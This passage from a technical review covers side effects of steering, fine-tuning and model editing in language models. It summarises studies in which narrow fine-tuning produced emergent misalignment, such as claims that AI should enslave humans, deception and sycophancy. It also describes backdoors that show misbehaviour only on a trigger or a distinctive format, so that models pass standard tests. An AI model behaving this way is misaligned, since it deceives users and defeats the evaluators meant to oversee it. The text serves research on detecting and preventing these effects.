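When the changes are squared and added up, harmful ones make up 84.3% of the total. Of 990 scores, 515 got worse, 343 improved and 132 stayed the same. The harmful changes were also nearly twice as large as the beneficial ones, by root mean square. The count leaves out political views, where neither direction is better.

Removing refusals, which attackers do deliberately, contributes about 72% of the squared changes in the table. But the harmful share is still about 78% when only the well-meant goals, reducing hallucination and bias, are counted.

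Siu and colleagues obtained these results after discarding any setting that shifted the model's predictions for the first token of its response by an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, the side effects of steering refusal and hallucination often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt met a condition also reduced side effects compared with unfiltered steering, but did not eliminate them.

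### Projecting out the other behavior

A developer who knows which behavior to protect can remove its direction from the steering vector. If $v_A$ is the vector for the wanted behavior and $v_B$ the vector for the behavior to protect, the new vector is

$$v_A' = v_A - \frac{v_A^\top v_B}{v_B^\top v_B}\,v_B,$$

which is exactly orthogonal to $v_B$.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Couplings* by creating links between behaviors. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated behaviors. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After this training alone, the model showed neither behavior. They then made a steering vector for one behavior and checked whether steering with it also produced the other.

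| Character | Steered behavior | Other behavior | Highest rate of the other behavior | Highest rate after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky | Explains like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | 70% | 60% |

The other behavior never appeared without steering, and it didn't appear when Hahm and colleagues steered a model that had not read the documents. Projecting that behavior out of the steering vector barely affected how often it could appear, though it changed which layers and strengths produced it most. The steered behavior still reached 100%, so the projection had not disabled the vector.

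Each rate is the highest that Hahm and colleagues found while varying the layer and strength, and the second behavior appeared only in limited ranges of both. They wrote only ten test questions per behavior, so small differences between the rates mean little. A developer might find a setting that avoids the second behavior, but would first have to know to test for it. Ong and colleagues also cite an earlier study of personality traits in which orthogonal steering vectors still interfered with each other.

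Orthogonality at one layer places no constraint on what later layers do with the two directions, and null-space weight edits have the same limitation. Suppose the layers in between act like the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the next few layers together multiply activations by the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$, they leave $(1,0)$ unchanged but turn $(0,1)$ into $(1,1)$. The two vectors were perpendicular when the developer added them, but after these layers their cosine is 0.71. A matrix keeps all perpendicular vectors perpendicular only if it just rotates or reflects them and scales them all equally, and nothing in training requires a model's layers to do that.

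Real layers are also nonlinear. Most models rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each attention and MLP step. If a developer adds a perpendicular vector half as long as the activation, the sum is about 12% longer than the original, and rescaling then shrinks the original part by about 11%. Later steps therefore receive a weaker version of every other feature, including those perpendicular to the steering vector.

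In the experiment with invented characters, a likely explanation is that later layers link a rubber-duck style to Ducky and then produce Ducky's other behavior. If so, removing the direction for discouraging friendships doesn't help much, because the later layers reconstruct it from the style. Hahm and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

### Less flattery, less learning from evidence

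Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a common target for steering. A sycophantic model may abandon a correct answer merely because the user objects. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether developers can reduce this tendency without making the model less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user provides evidence.

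Each test has two turns. If the model's first answer is correct, the user proposes a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. If the first answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the right one. Before any intervention, four models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families gave in to pressure in 17% to 74% of cases on average, and corrected themselves in 54% to 64% of cases after receiving the note.

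Ma and colleagues first trained the models to resist pressure, using pairs of better and worse answers. This worked in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became worse at using evidence presented in at least one of two ways. In the clearest case, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often on a fact-checking dataset, but corrected its own mistakes about 50 points less often. Training the models to resist pressure and use evidence together still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations. They report the same trade-off for steering.

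Giving in to pressure and using evidence overlap inside the models. On one dataset, between 32 and 45 of the 50 MLP neurons that contributed most to giving in were also among the top 50 for using evidence. The steering directions for the two behaviors had a cosine similarity of about 0.6. Part of this overlap may come from how Ma and colleagues computed the directions. They compared activations after pressure or evidence with activations when there was no second message, so both directions probably include the model's general response to a follow-up.

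They then made the two directions orthogonal before steering. This removes the part the directions share, which at a cosine of 0.6 leaves each vector with 80% of its length. They tested 36 settings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and called a setting selective if the model gave in no more often than before and used evidence better in both presentations. Orthogonalizing raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10.

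The improvement was uneven. The number of selective settings rose from zero to three on Llama-3.2-3B and from three to five on Gemma-3-4B, but fell from two to one on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the gains were small enough to be noise. In Qwen3-8B's only selective setting, the model gave in as often as before and used evidence 1.3 points better. The original vectors produced the best result on Gemma-3-4B, where the model gave in 10.3 points less often and used evidence 6.2 to 9.9 points better.

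## Does fine-tuning on a narrow task stay narrow?

Fine-tuning on a narrow task often changes a model's answers to unrelated questions. In the best-known cases, training on examples from a single subject made a model hostile to humans, shifted its politics or made it answer as if it were the 19th century. The effect is usually strongest on questions that resemble the training data, and its size varies a lot between models and even with the format of the examples.

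Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to produce the desired outputs on the target inputs, but its training objective has no term that penalizes changes in behavior on other inputs.

### Insecure code and broad harm

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code and not tell the user about the flaws. Afterwards, the model's output on questions unrelated to code included malicious advice, deception and claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

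Most of the model's answers remained normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes the original figures. After training on 6,000 examples, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance, so the choice of questions alone more than tripled the rate.

When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user had a good reason to want insecure code, such as a computer security class, emergent misalignment did not appear. The code was nearly the same, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind it. They also trained a model with a backdoor, which wrote insecure code and showed broad misalignment only when the prompt contained a trigger, so testing it without the trigger would reveal neither problem.

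The educational control does not always produce less misalignment than the insecure code. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where misalignment was rare. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that even training on secure code can cause misalignment. Gemma 2 2B gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning, 97 after training on insecure code and 56 after training on secure code.

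A larger comparison suggests that these are exceptions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers. They tested for eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test questions from the same domain as the training data. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behavior, so fine-tuning alone rarely has this effect. The models trained on the harmful datasets differed in which behaviors had changed, even when their overall rates of misalignment were nearly the same.

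### Harmless examples can spread too

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior on unrelated inputs even when the training data is harmless. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asks for the name of a bird species and the assistant gives a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then answered other questions as if it were still the 19th century. It said there were 38 US states and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

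In another experiment, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish, and it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The model's internal features for Israel in general became stronger, but those for Israeli food did not. The researchers chose these cases, so the results show that narrow training can affect behavior on other topics, but not how often it does. They offer no general rule for predicting when this will happen.

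Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, measured the effect more systematically. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had another language model answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry and factually defensible and didn't mention parties or politicians, and all the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation screening. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each dataset and scored its answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

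The right-leaning model's answers on other subjects moved right by 0.19 on average, and the left-leaning model's moved left by 0.17. The shift extended to everyday subjects such as vacation planning and food choices, but answers to neutral control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. Scores on grade-school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original.

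Fine-tuning on more ordinary business data had a similar effect. Fifty examples of workplace advice, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved the model's other answers to the left by 0.15. Even the balanced economics answers moved the model slightly to the right.

Some of the change had no clear political direction. The right-leaning model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts designed to draw out extreme left-wing views. The training apparently also made the model more willing to go along with leading questions.

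Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with putting five of the training examples in the prompt. On new economics questions, the prompt reproduced most of the shift caused by fine-tuning. On other subjects, it usually moved answers in the same direction but much less than fine-tuning did, and with the right-leaning data it often barely moved them. A developer can use such a prompt as a quick preview of fine-tuning, but a small shift in the preview doesn't mean that fine-tuning will be safe.

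The size of the effect depends on the model. In Gemma 3 12B, the average shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Tone also matters. After Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a model on accurate food-safety answers rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine, its answers about science became 0.24 more credulous on a similar scale. But its answers to neutral control questions moved by 0.27, so much of the 0.24 shift may reflect the wellness voice.

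### Traces in unrelated text

A narrowly fine-tuned model can give normal answers and still differ from the original on almost any text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 such models. Some had learned false facts from artificial documents, others gave bad advice, and one had acquired a fondness for cats. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations, in the middle layer, at each of the first five tokens:

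$$\bar\delta_j = \text{mean}\big(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j - h^{\text{original}}_j\big).$$

Minder and colleagues compared models' activations on unrelated text before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found that the average difference revealed the training topic. If fine-tuning affected only its target inputs, this difference would be close to zero or carry no information about the training. When they added the difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model began to insert recipes into answers to unrelated requests.

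A language model was then given the results and asked to work out what each fine-tuned model had learned. With five test questions, it identified the broad aim for 91% of the models. Without the activation differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 test questions.

These traces also affect the output. In a Qwen model and a Llama model, removing the component of the activations along $\bar\delta_j$ made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training documents but better at predicting ordinary text. The strongest claim of locality, that fine-tuning leaves output distributions on other inputs unchanged, is therefore false for these two models. The result for a Gemma model was unclear because replacing any part of its activations did some damage.

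Minder and colleagues interpret the traces as overfitting. Every training document concerns the same topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic regardless of the text. Broader training, such as turning a raw language model into a chatbot, left few or no detectable traces.

### Where the spread weakens

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the harm from fine-tuning is greatest on prompts that the original model represents much like the training data. They selected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they took the original model's activation $h$ at the last token and compared it with $\mu$, the average activation over the training prompts:

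$$\text{distance} = 1-\cos(h,\mu).$$

After fine-tuning, another language model scored the model's answers for harm from 0 to 100. Harm tended to fall as distance increased, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern isn't just due to some prompts inviting harmful answers from any model.

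The correlation makes individual prompts look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the harm scores in groups of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the variation between similar prompts. They also report only the best layer for each combination, although many other layers showed the same trend. In three of the four datasets, all except insecure code, the nearest prompts were also the most open-ended, so distance may partly measure how much freedom a prompt leaves the model.

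Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers to individual questions would be afterward. The predictions explained only 20% to 50% of the variance on questions left out of the fit, but a developer could still use them to choose which questions to test first.

The format of the training data also affects the misalignment rate. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code in which a function returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to people asking for advice. Changing only the format cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average, with the advice format producing more misalignment than the code format. The test questions are conversational, so they also resemble the advice format more.

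But distance doesn't predict how the harm score changes when someone slightly alters a prompt. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question changed the score by an average of 52 to 74 points across the variants. Distance from the training data had almost no correlation with these changes (−0.06 to −0.12), and it predicted the effect of paraphrasing little better. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the harm scores of the 822 prompts was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. One harmless answer is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to the same question with slightly different wording.

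Superficial properties of the data can also mislead researchers about how easily misalignment can be reversed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and keep it aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

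They conclude that the apparent rapid realignment was largely an effect of length. Nadaf draws a narrower conclusion, that the result removes the apparent immunity to further bad training but not the original misalignment. The result comes from one model and mainly from one kind of advice.

### Why doesn't the model learn the narrow rule?

The bird-name data fit two rules equally well. The model could use a 19th-century voice only when someone asks about birds, or it could use that voice everywhere. Betley, Cocola and colleagues describe the choice in Bayesian terms, which one can write as

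$$\frac{P(\text{broad}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{narrow}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{broad})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{narrow})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}.$$

Both rules produce the same bird names, so the first ratio on the right is about 1. The outcome then depends on which rule was more probable under the model before fine-tuning. The model's original training text contains many 19th-century speakers but presumably nobody who speaks that way only about birds. In earlier work on bad medical advice, a narrow solution also needed larger weight changes than a broad one to fit the training data equally well.

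Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate changed during training. They looked for a run that fit the data at least as well as another but led to clearly less harmful behavior on other inputs, and found no meaningful difference. Ordinary training apparently doesn't reach a narrow solution by chance, at least with these schedules.

This argument explains why the model could learn the broad rule rather than the narrow one, but not what that rule consists of inside the model. Researchers have proposed three main answers.

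#### A shared persona

One explanation is that the model represents what kind of person is writing. Bad advice in one subject is evidence of a reckless or malicious writer, so a model fine-tuned on such advice would write as that character on every subject.

Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in its activations had to come from the description. Nadaf repeated this in four subjects and found a small set of activation directions for each. These sets overlapped far more than random ones would, and mostly differed from the directions for writing style.

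The main test removed the component of the activations along these persona directions throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are strong causal evidence that the directions can affect broad misalignment.

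The projection also removed the narrow behavior, cutting the share of answers that gave the intended bad advice from 90.2% to zero. Nadaf points out that both results come from the same alignment score, so anything that improved all answers would produce both. The projection may have removed the ability to play any bad character, or made the model better behaved everywhere. All the measurements come from one model.

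When Nadaf removed the same directions after fine-tuning, this eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Preventing two kinds of weight matrix from changing along these directions during training barely changed misalignment, which was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. The misaligned behavior evidently doesn't require those matrices to write directly along the persona directions. Similarly, later layers can reconstruct a direction that has been removed from a steering vector.

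Li and colleagues argue against the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to one general evil persona. When they prompted a model to act evil, the average correlation between harm and distance from the training data was near zero (−0.08). After fine-tuning on insecure code, the correlation was −0.75. This rules out a complete switch that applies equally to every prompt, but not a persona that becomes stronger as the prompt gets closer to the training data.

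Different datasets don't always produce the same internal change, which is a more serious problem for the persona account. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%. Nadaf found that three fine-tuned models had changed in very similar ways, but all three were trained on advice, so this result doesn't show that code has the same effect.

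#### Overlapping features

Minegishi and colleagues instead explain the spread by superposition. Suppose that fine-tuning moves an activation by $\alpha d_t$, along the direction $d_t$ of the target feature. The strength of another feature with direction $d_j$ then changes by

$$\Delta f_j \approx \alpha\,d_j^\top d_t.$$

A harmful feature could therefore become stronger just because its direction overlaps with the direction for insecure code. This resembles the gradient inner-product formula for changes to shared weights, with feature directions in place of gradients.

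Minegishi and colleagues found the features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They picked the 100 features that best distinguished insecure from secure code, did the same for secure code and for toxic text, and compared the sets.

| Model | Insecure code: similarity to toxic features | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Secure code: similarity to toxic features | Misaligned answers after secure code |
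|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.209 | 97 | 0.047 | 56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.173 | 63 | 0.044 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.139 | 6 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.303 | 35 | 0.045 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 81 | 0.076 | 11 |

In every model, the features for insecure code were closer to the toxic features than those for secure code were, and insecure code caused more misalignment. Within the Gemma family, misalignment from insecure code also fell as similarity fell. This pattern does not hold across families. Llama had the highest similarity but gave fewer misaligned answers than three of the other four models. Similarity also does not explain the effect of secure code in the Gemma models, where similarity stayed at about 0.05 while the number of misaligned answers ranged from 0 to 56.

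Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational. They did not move the features closer together or farther apart to see whether misalignment changed. Their formula also covers only a small shift in one layer, whereas fine-tuning changes many layers over many steps.

One experiment used this theory to filter the training data, a mixture of secure and insecure code. Removing the half of the examples closest to toxic features reduced misaligned answers from 87 to 57, while removing a random half reduced them only to 84. This fits the theory, but the filter may have worked just by picking out the insecure examples. Filtering out examples that a language model judged harmful worked almost as well, reducing misaligned answers to 59.

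#### Ordinary generalization

Li and colleagues think that emergent misalignment needs no special mechanism. A model that learns to answer some prompts badly will also answer similar prompts badly, and its activations determine which prompts are similar. This account best explains why the harm fades with distance from the training prompts and changes with format. It also covers data unrelated to toxicity or malice, such as the bird names. But it explains little about why the model treats two prompts as similar, and distance doesn't predict the effect of small changes in wording.

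The three accounts are largely compatible. A persona could be part of what makes two prompts similar in the model's activations, and superposition could be one reason strengthening a narrow feature also strengthens that persona. The persona account has the most direct experimental support, because researchers have both removed and added the proposed cause. Besides the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf cites earlier studies in which persona-like features controlled misalignment in both directions. The distance account makes the most widely tested prediction of where harm will appear.

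### What does it cost to keep the change narrow?

If ordinary training tends to teach a model the broad rule, a developer has to change the training so that the model learns the narrow one. All the remedies below do this, but many also weaken the intended behavior.

#### Penalizing changes on other data

One option is to add a KL penalty on a set $A$ of prompts where behavior should stay the same. If $p_0$ is the original model and $p$ the model in training, the objective becomes

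$$\mathrm{CE}(\text{task}) + \lambda\,\text{mean}_{x\in A}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared this KL penalty with six other methods. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and used only about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to keep its behavior normal on other subjects. The KL penalty and a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers gave the best trade-offs, but settings that better protected general behavior still weakened the intended medical behavior.

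Simply mixing the 300 examples into the training data slightly worsened general behavior. Giving them more weight did help, at a greater cost to the task. This is surprising, because the two approaches are closely related. If the original model wrote the answers in the mixture, then the expected loss on them is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}[-\log p(y\mid x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p) + H(p_0),$$

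where the entropy $H(p_0)$ doesn't depend on the model in training. With unlimited samples, the two methods would have the same optimum. With 300 examples, the model can memorize one fixed answer to each prompt, while the KL penalty constrains the probabilities of all the alternatives at every token. If the answers came from another source, the mixture would also pull the model away from its original behavior.

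In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Every answer that users proposed in the training data was correct, and the assistant agreed with it. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine. Here the best result came from removing the part of each training step that pointed along the gradients of the protected examples. To first order, the remaining step does not change the model's loss on those examples. Results varied widely between the six runs of each method.

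The protection extended mainly to questions similar to the protected data. Examples of correcting a user about capital cities did not stop the model from agreeing when a user gave a wrong greatest common divisor; only examples about greatest common divisors did.

#### Blocking chosen features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalize changes inside the model instead. They first let Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct become misaligned by training it on bad financial advice. They then searched for features that had changed and that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. This left 20 features. Let $K^+$ be those that rise with misalignment, $K^-$ those that fall, $z_k$ the strength of feature $k$ and $z_k^0$ its strength in the original model. A new training run then adds the penalty

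$$\lambda\,\text{mean}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^0)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^0-z_k)^2\Big].$$

The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction, so the model can still change in other ways. The 20 features from financial advice also worked for other kinds of training data, including bad legal advice and vulnerable code. On average across six kinds of data, one setting reduced misalignment by 93%, while the intended behavior became 4.1% less frequent and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Stronger penalties reduced misalignment by about 95%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report a better trade-off than with a KL penalty, steering or inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts explicitly request the bad behavior to make the model less likely to adopt it generally.

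| Remedy | Effect on unrelated questions | Effect on the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking 20 features, moderate penalty | Misaligned answers fell from 40% to 21% | Little change |
| Blocking 20 features, strong penalty, average of six tasks | 93% less misalignment | 4.1% less of the intended behavior |
| Removing persona directions during training (Nadaf) | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | Intended behavior fell from 90.2% to zero |
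| Removing the half of the data nearest to toxic features (Minegishi and colleagues) | Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57 | Slightly worse prediction of insecure code |

Nadaf's method and this one both restrict the model's activations during training, but the feature penalty kept most of the bad advice and the projection kept none. Bad advice in one subject can therefore largely coexist with normal behavior elsewhere, even though ordinary training doesn't produce this combination.

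The effect of the feature penalty may not last. The figures for it all come from a single pass through the training data, and over further passes misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the blocked one didn't prevent this. A new search found other features in the same layer that could produce misalignment, and blocking those as well kept the rate lower. The model apparently came to represent much the same thing in another way, as one would expect if 20 features cover only part of the directions that lead to the behavior.

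Nadaf also cites Drake and Eberstadt, who tried to reduce misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model by steering it away from a persona direction during training. Misalignment instead rose from 24% to 51%.

#### Mixing in ordinary data

Mixing ordinary examples into the training data is the simplest remedy, but its results vary. Minder and colleagues added web text to documents that taught false facts. Adding one part web text to ten parts training documents substantially weakened the traces in the activations, and with equal parts, a language model could no longer reliably identify the training topic. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model.

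Graham and colleagues mixed their economics answers with an equal amount of general assistant data. The left-leaning model kept about half of its political shift, which remained significant in all ten categories tested. The right-leaning model's shift remained significant in only two. Mixing in general data can therefore remove most of a side effect in one case and only part of it in a very similar one.

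A toy experiment by Azarbal and colleagues shows why the choice of examples matters. They taught a small Gemma model a rule that assigns colors to points. Each prompt also contained a word from one of seven categories. They then retrained the model to use different colors when the word named a positive emotion, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. After they added examples with one word from another category, the model usually got that word right but still failed on most others. With five words, the improvement began to spread to other categories. Accuracy was hardest to recover on negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the changed category.

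A developer would therefore need to know roughly where the boundary of the intended change is and have examples close to it. For the bird names, the developer would have to think of asking about the number of US states or recent inventions. Feature blocking has a similar requirement, because it starts from a model that already shows the unwanted behavior.

Mixing ordinary examples into the training data can also hide the problem, by teaching the model to show the unwanted behavior only on certain prompts. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless personal facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, and the model took on his persona. They then put these examples in a distinctive format and mixed them into a dataset that was 97% ordinary examples. The model behaved normally on ordinary prompts and took on the persona when a prompt used the format.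 Domingues and colleagues note that some remedies for emergent misalignment produce models that pass the standard tests but still misbehave when the context resembles the harmful training data.

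## Can the change be confined by a switch or a separate module?

Yes, on every input for which the switch stays off. A developer can keep the original weights and put the new behavior in a separate component, which runs only when a gate recognizes a target input. If $f$ is the original model, $f'$ the model with the component running and $g(x)$ the gate's output, the edited model is

$$f_e(x)=\begin{cases} f'(x) & \text{if } g(x)=1 \text{ (open),}\\ f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=0 \text{ (shut).}\end{cases}$$

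While the gate is shut, the model runs the same computation with the same weights as before, so its output distribution is identical and the KL divergence is exactly zero. None of the weight edits in the earlier experiments had this guarantee. But the guarantee depends entirely on the gate, which is a classifier and makes mistakes.

### What a small error rate means

Suppose a gate opens for 95% of target queries (its recall) and 0.1% of other queries (its false-alarm rate). If the system receives 1,000 target queries and a million others, the gate opens for 950 targets and 1,000 others. It classifies 99.9% of all queries correctly, yet more than half of the queries it opens for are not targets.

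These false alarms would barely affect an average. Even if each one caused a KL divergence of 5, which is a drastic change, the average over the million queries the edit shouldn't affect would be only 0.005. The 1,000 people whose queries set off false alarms would still get answers based on an edit that has nothing to do with their questions.

False matches also add up as the number of edits grows. If a gate compares each query with 1,000 stored edits and false matches are independent, the total false-match rate stays at 0.1% only if each edit matches no more than about one in a million of the queries it wasn't meant for.

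### Four places for a gate

The gate can sit in front of the model and read the text of the query. Mitchell and colleagues built such a system, SERAC, which never needs access to the original model's weights:

1. Store each edit as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson".
2. For each new query, use a small scope classifier to estimate the probability that the query falls within the scope of each stored edit.
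3. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, pass the query and that edit to a second, usually smaller language model, which answers as if the edit were true.
4. Otherwise, let the original model answer.

On question answering, the classifier wrongly treated 0.4% of easy unrelated questions as covered by an edit, and 3.3% of hard ones, which closely resembled an edit. On fact-checking, the error rates were 0.7% for easy claims and 29.4% for hard ones. The hard claims often differ from an edit only in a number, such as 105,000 versus 111,000 coronavirus deaths. A classifier that compared one summary vector for the edit with one for the query changed 24.7% of the fact-checking answers that should have stayed the same. A classifier that processed both texts together changed only 7.4%, but for each query it has to run once per stored edit.

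*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the gate inside the model. When the model makes an error, GRACE stores the activation entering a chosen layer as a key, with a radius around it. It then trains a replacement for that layer's output until the model gives the right answer, and stores the replacement with the key. If a later query's activation falls within the radius of the nearest key, the stored output replaces the layer's own; otherwise the layer runs normally. When a new edit is near an old key, GRACE enlarges the old radius if both edits have the same answer. If the answers differ, it adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

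A larger starting radius makes edits more general but interferes with more unrelated inputs. In one test, Hartvigsen and colleagues edited a classifier of US Supreme Court documents to follow newer categorization rules. After 381 edits, its accuracy on older documents had fallen from 99% to 81%. GRACE never changes the original weights, so the loss must have come from edits being applied to inputs they weren't meant for. This is a severe test, because similar documents from different periods can need different labels.

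Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, instead copy one of the model's MLP matrices and edit only the copy. If $W$ is the original matrix, $W'$ the edited copy and $a$ the incoming activation, WISE uses the copy when

$$\|a\,(W'-W)\| > \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the smallest value recorded for any edited query. The left side is the size of the shift that the edit would cause for this input. WISE therefore discards the edit wherever its effect would be small and keeps it wherever the effect would be large. Training adds a penalty that keeps the shift small for unrelated queries and large for edited ones.

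After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, WISE left every tested answer to unrelated questions unchanged. Without the training penalty, locality fell to 72%, but efficacy rose from 77% to 84% and generality from 72% to 79%. The unrelated questions came from a different dataset than the edits, so the gate only had to distinguish two kinds of question. The test didn't check whether the gate could distinguish a question about Humphrey's employer from the same question about Mike.

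Developers can gate a steering vector in much the same way. They choose a direction $c$ that indicates a condition, for example that the user is asking for something harmful, and add the steering vector $v$ only if the activation $h$ points far enough along it:

$$h'=\begin{cases} h+\alpha v & \text{if } c^\top h>\tau,\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Unlike plain steering, gated steering can leave some inputs unchanged, but Siu and colleagues still found some side effects. The gate limits which inputs the vector affects, but not which behaviors. When the gate is open, a vector meant to reduce flattery can also change the model's honesty or its political answers.

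It also matters how often the gate runs. If it checks every token of a 500-token answer, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 39\%.$$

Errors on neighboring tokens probably occur together, which would lower this figure, but a check of the prompt alone can err only once.

### Shared words can open the gate

Gates based on activations assume that a rewording of an edited question lies closer to it than an unrelated question does. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) found in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* that this assumption is often false. For example, the edited prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" may lie closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to its own rewording, "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". Any distance threshold large enough to include the rewording then also includes the Portsmouth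 prompt. In an early layer, the unrelated prompt was closer than the rewording for 11% of sampled edits in Llama-2-7B, 10% in GPT-2 XL and 46% in the much smaller T5-small.

Their remedy, PENME, passes the activations through a small extra network before comparing them. Training pulls each edit toward its rewordings and pushes it away from lookalikes and other edits. On new examples, the share of edits with a lookalike closer than a rewording fell to 0% in Llama-2-7B, 2.8% in GPT-2 XL and 6.4% in T5-small. Distances still vary from edit to edit, so a lookalike can fall within the radius of another edit.

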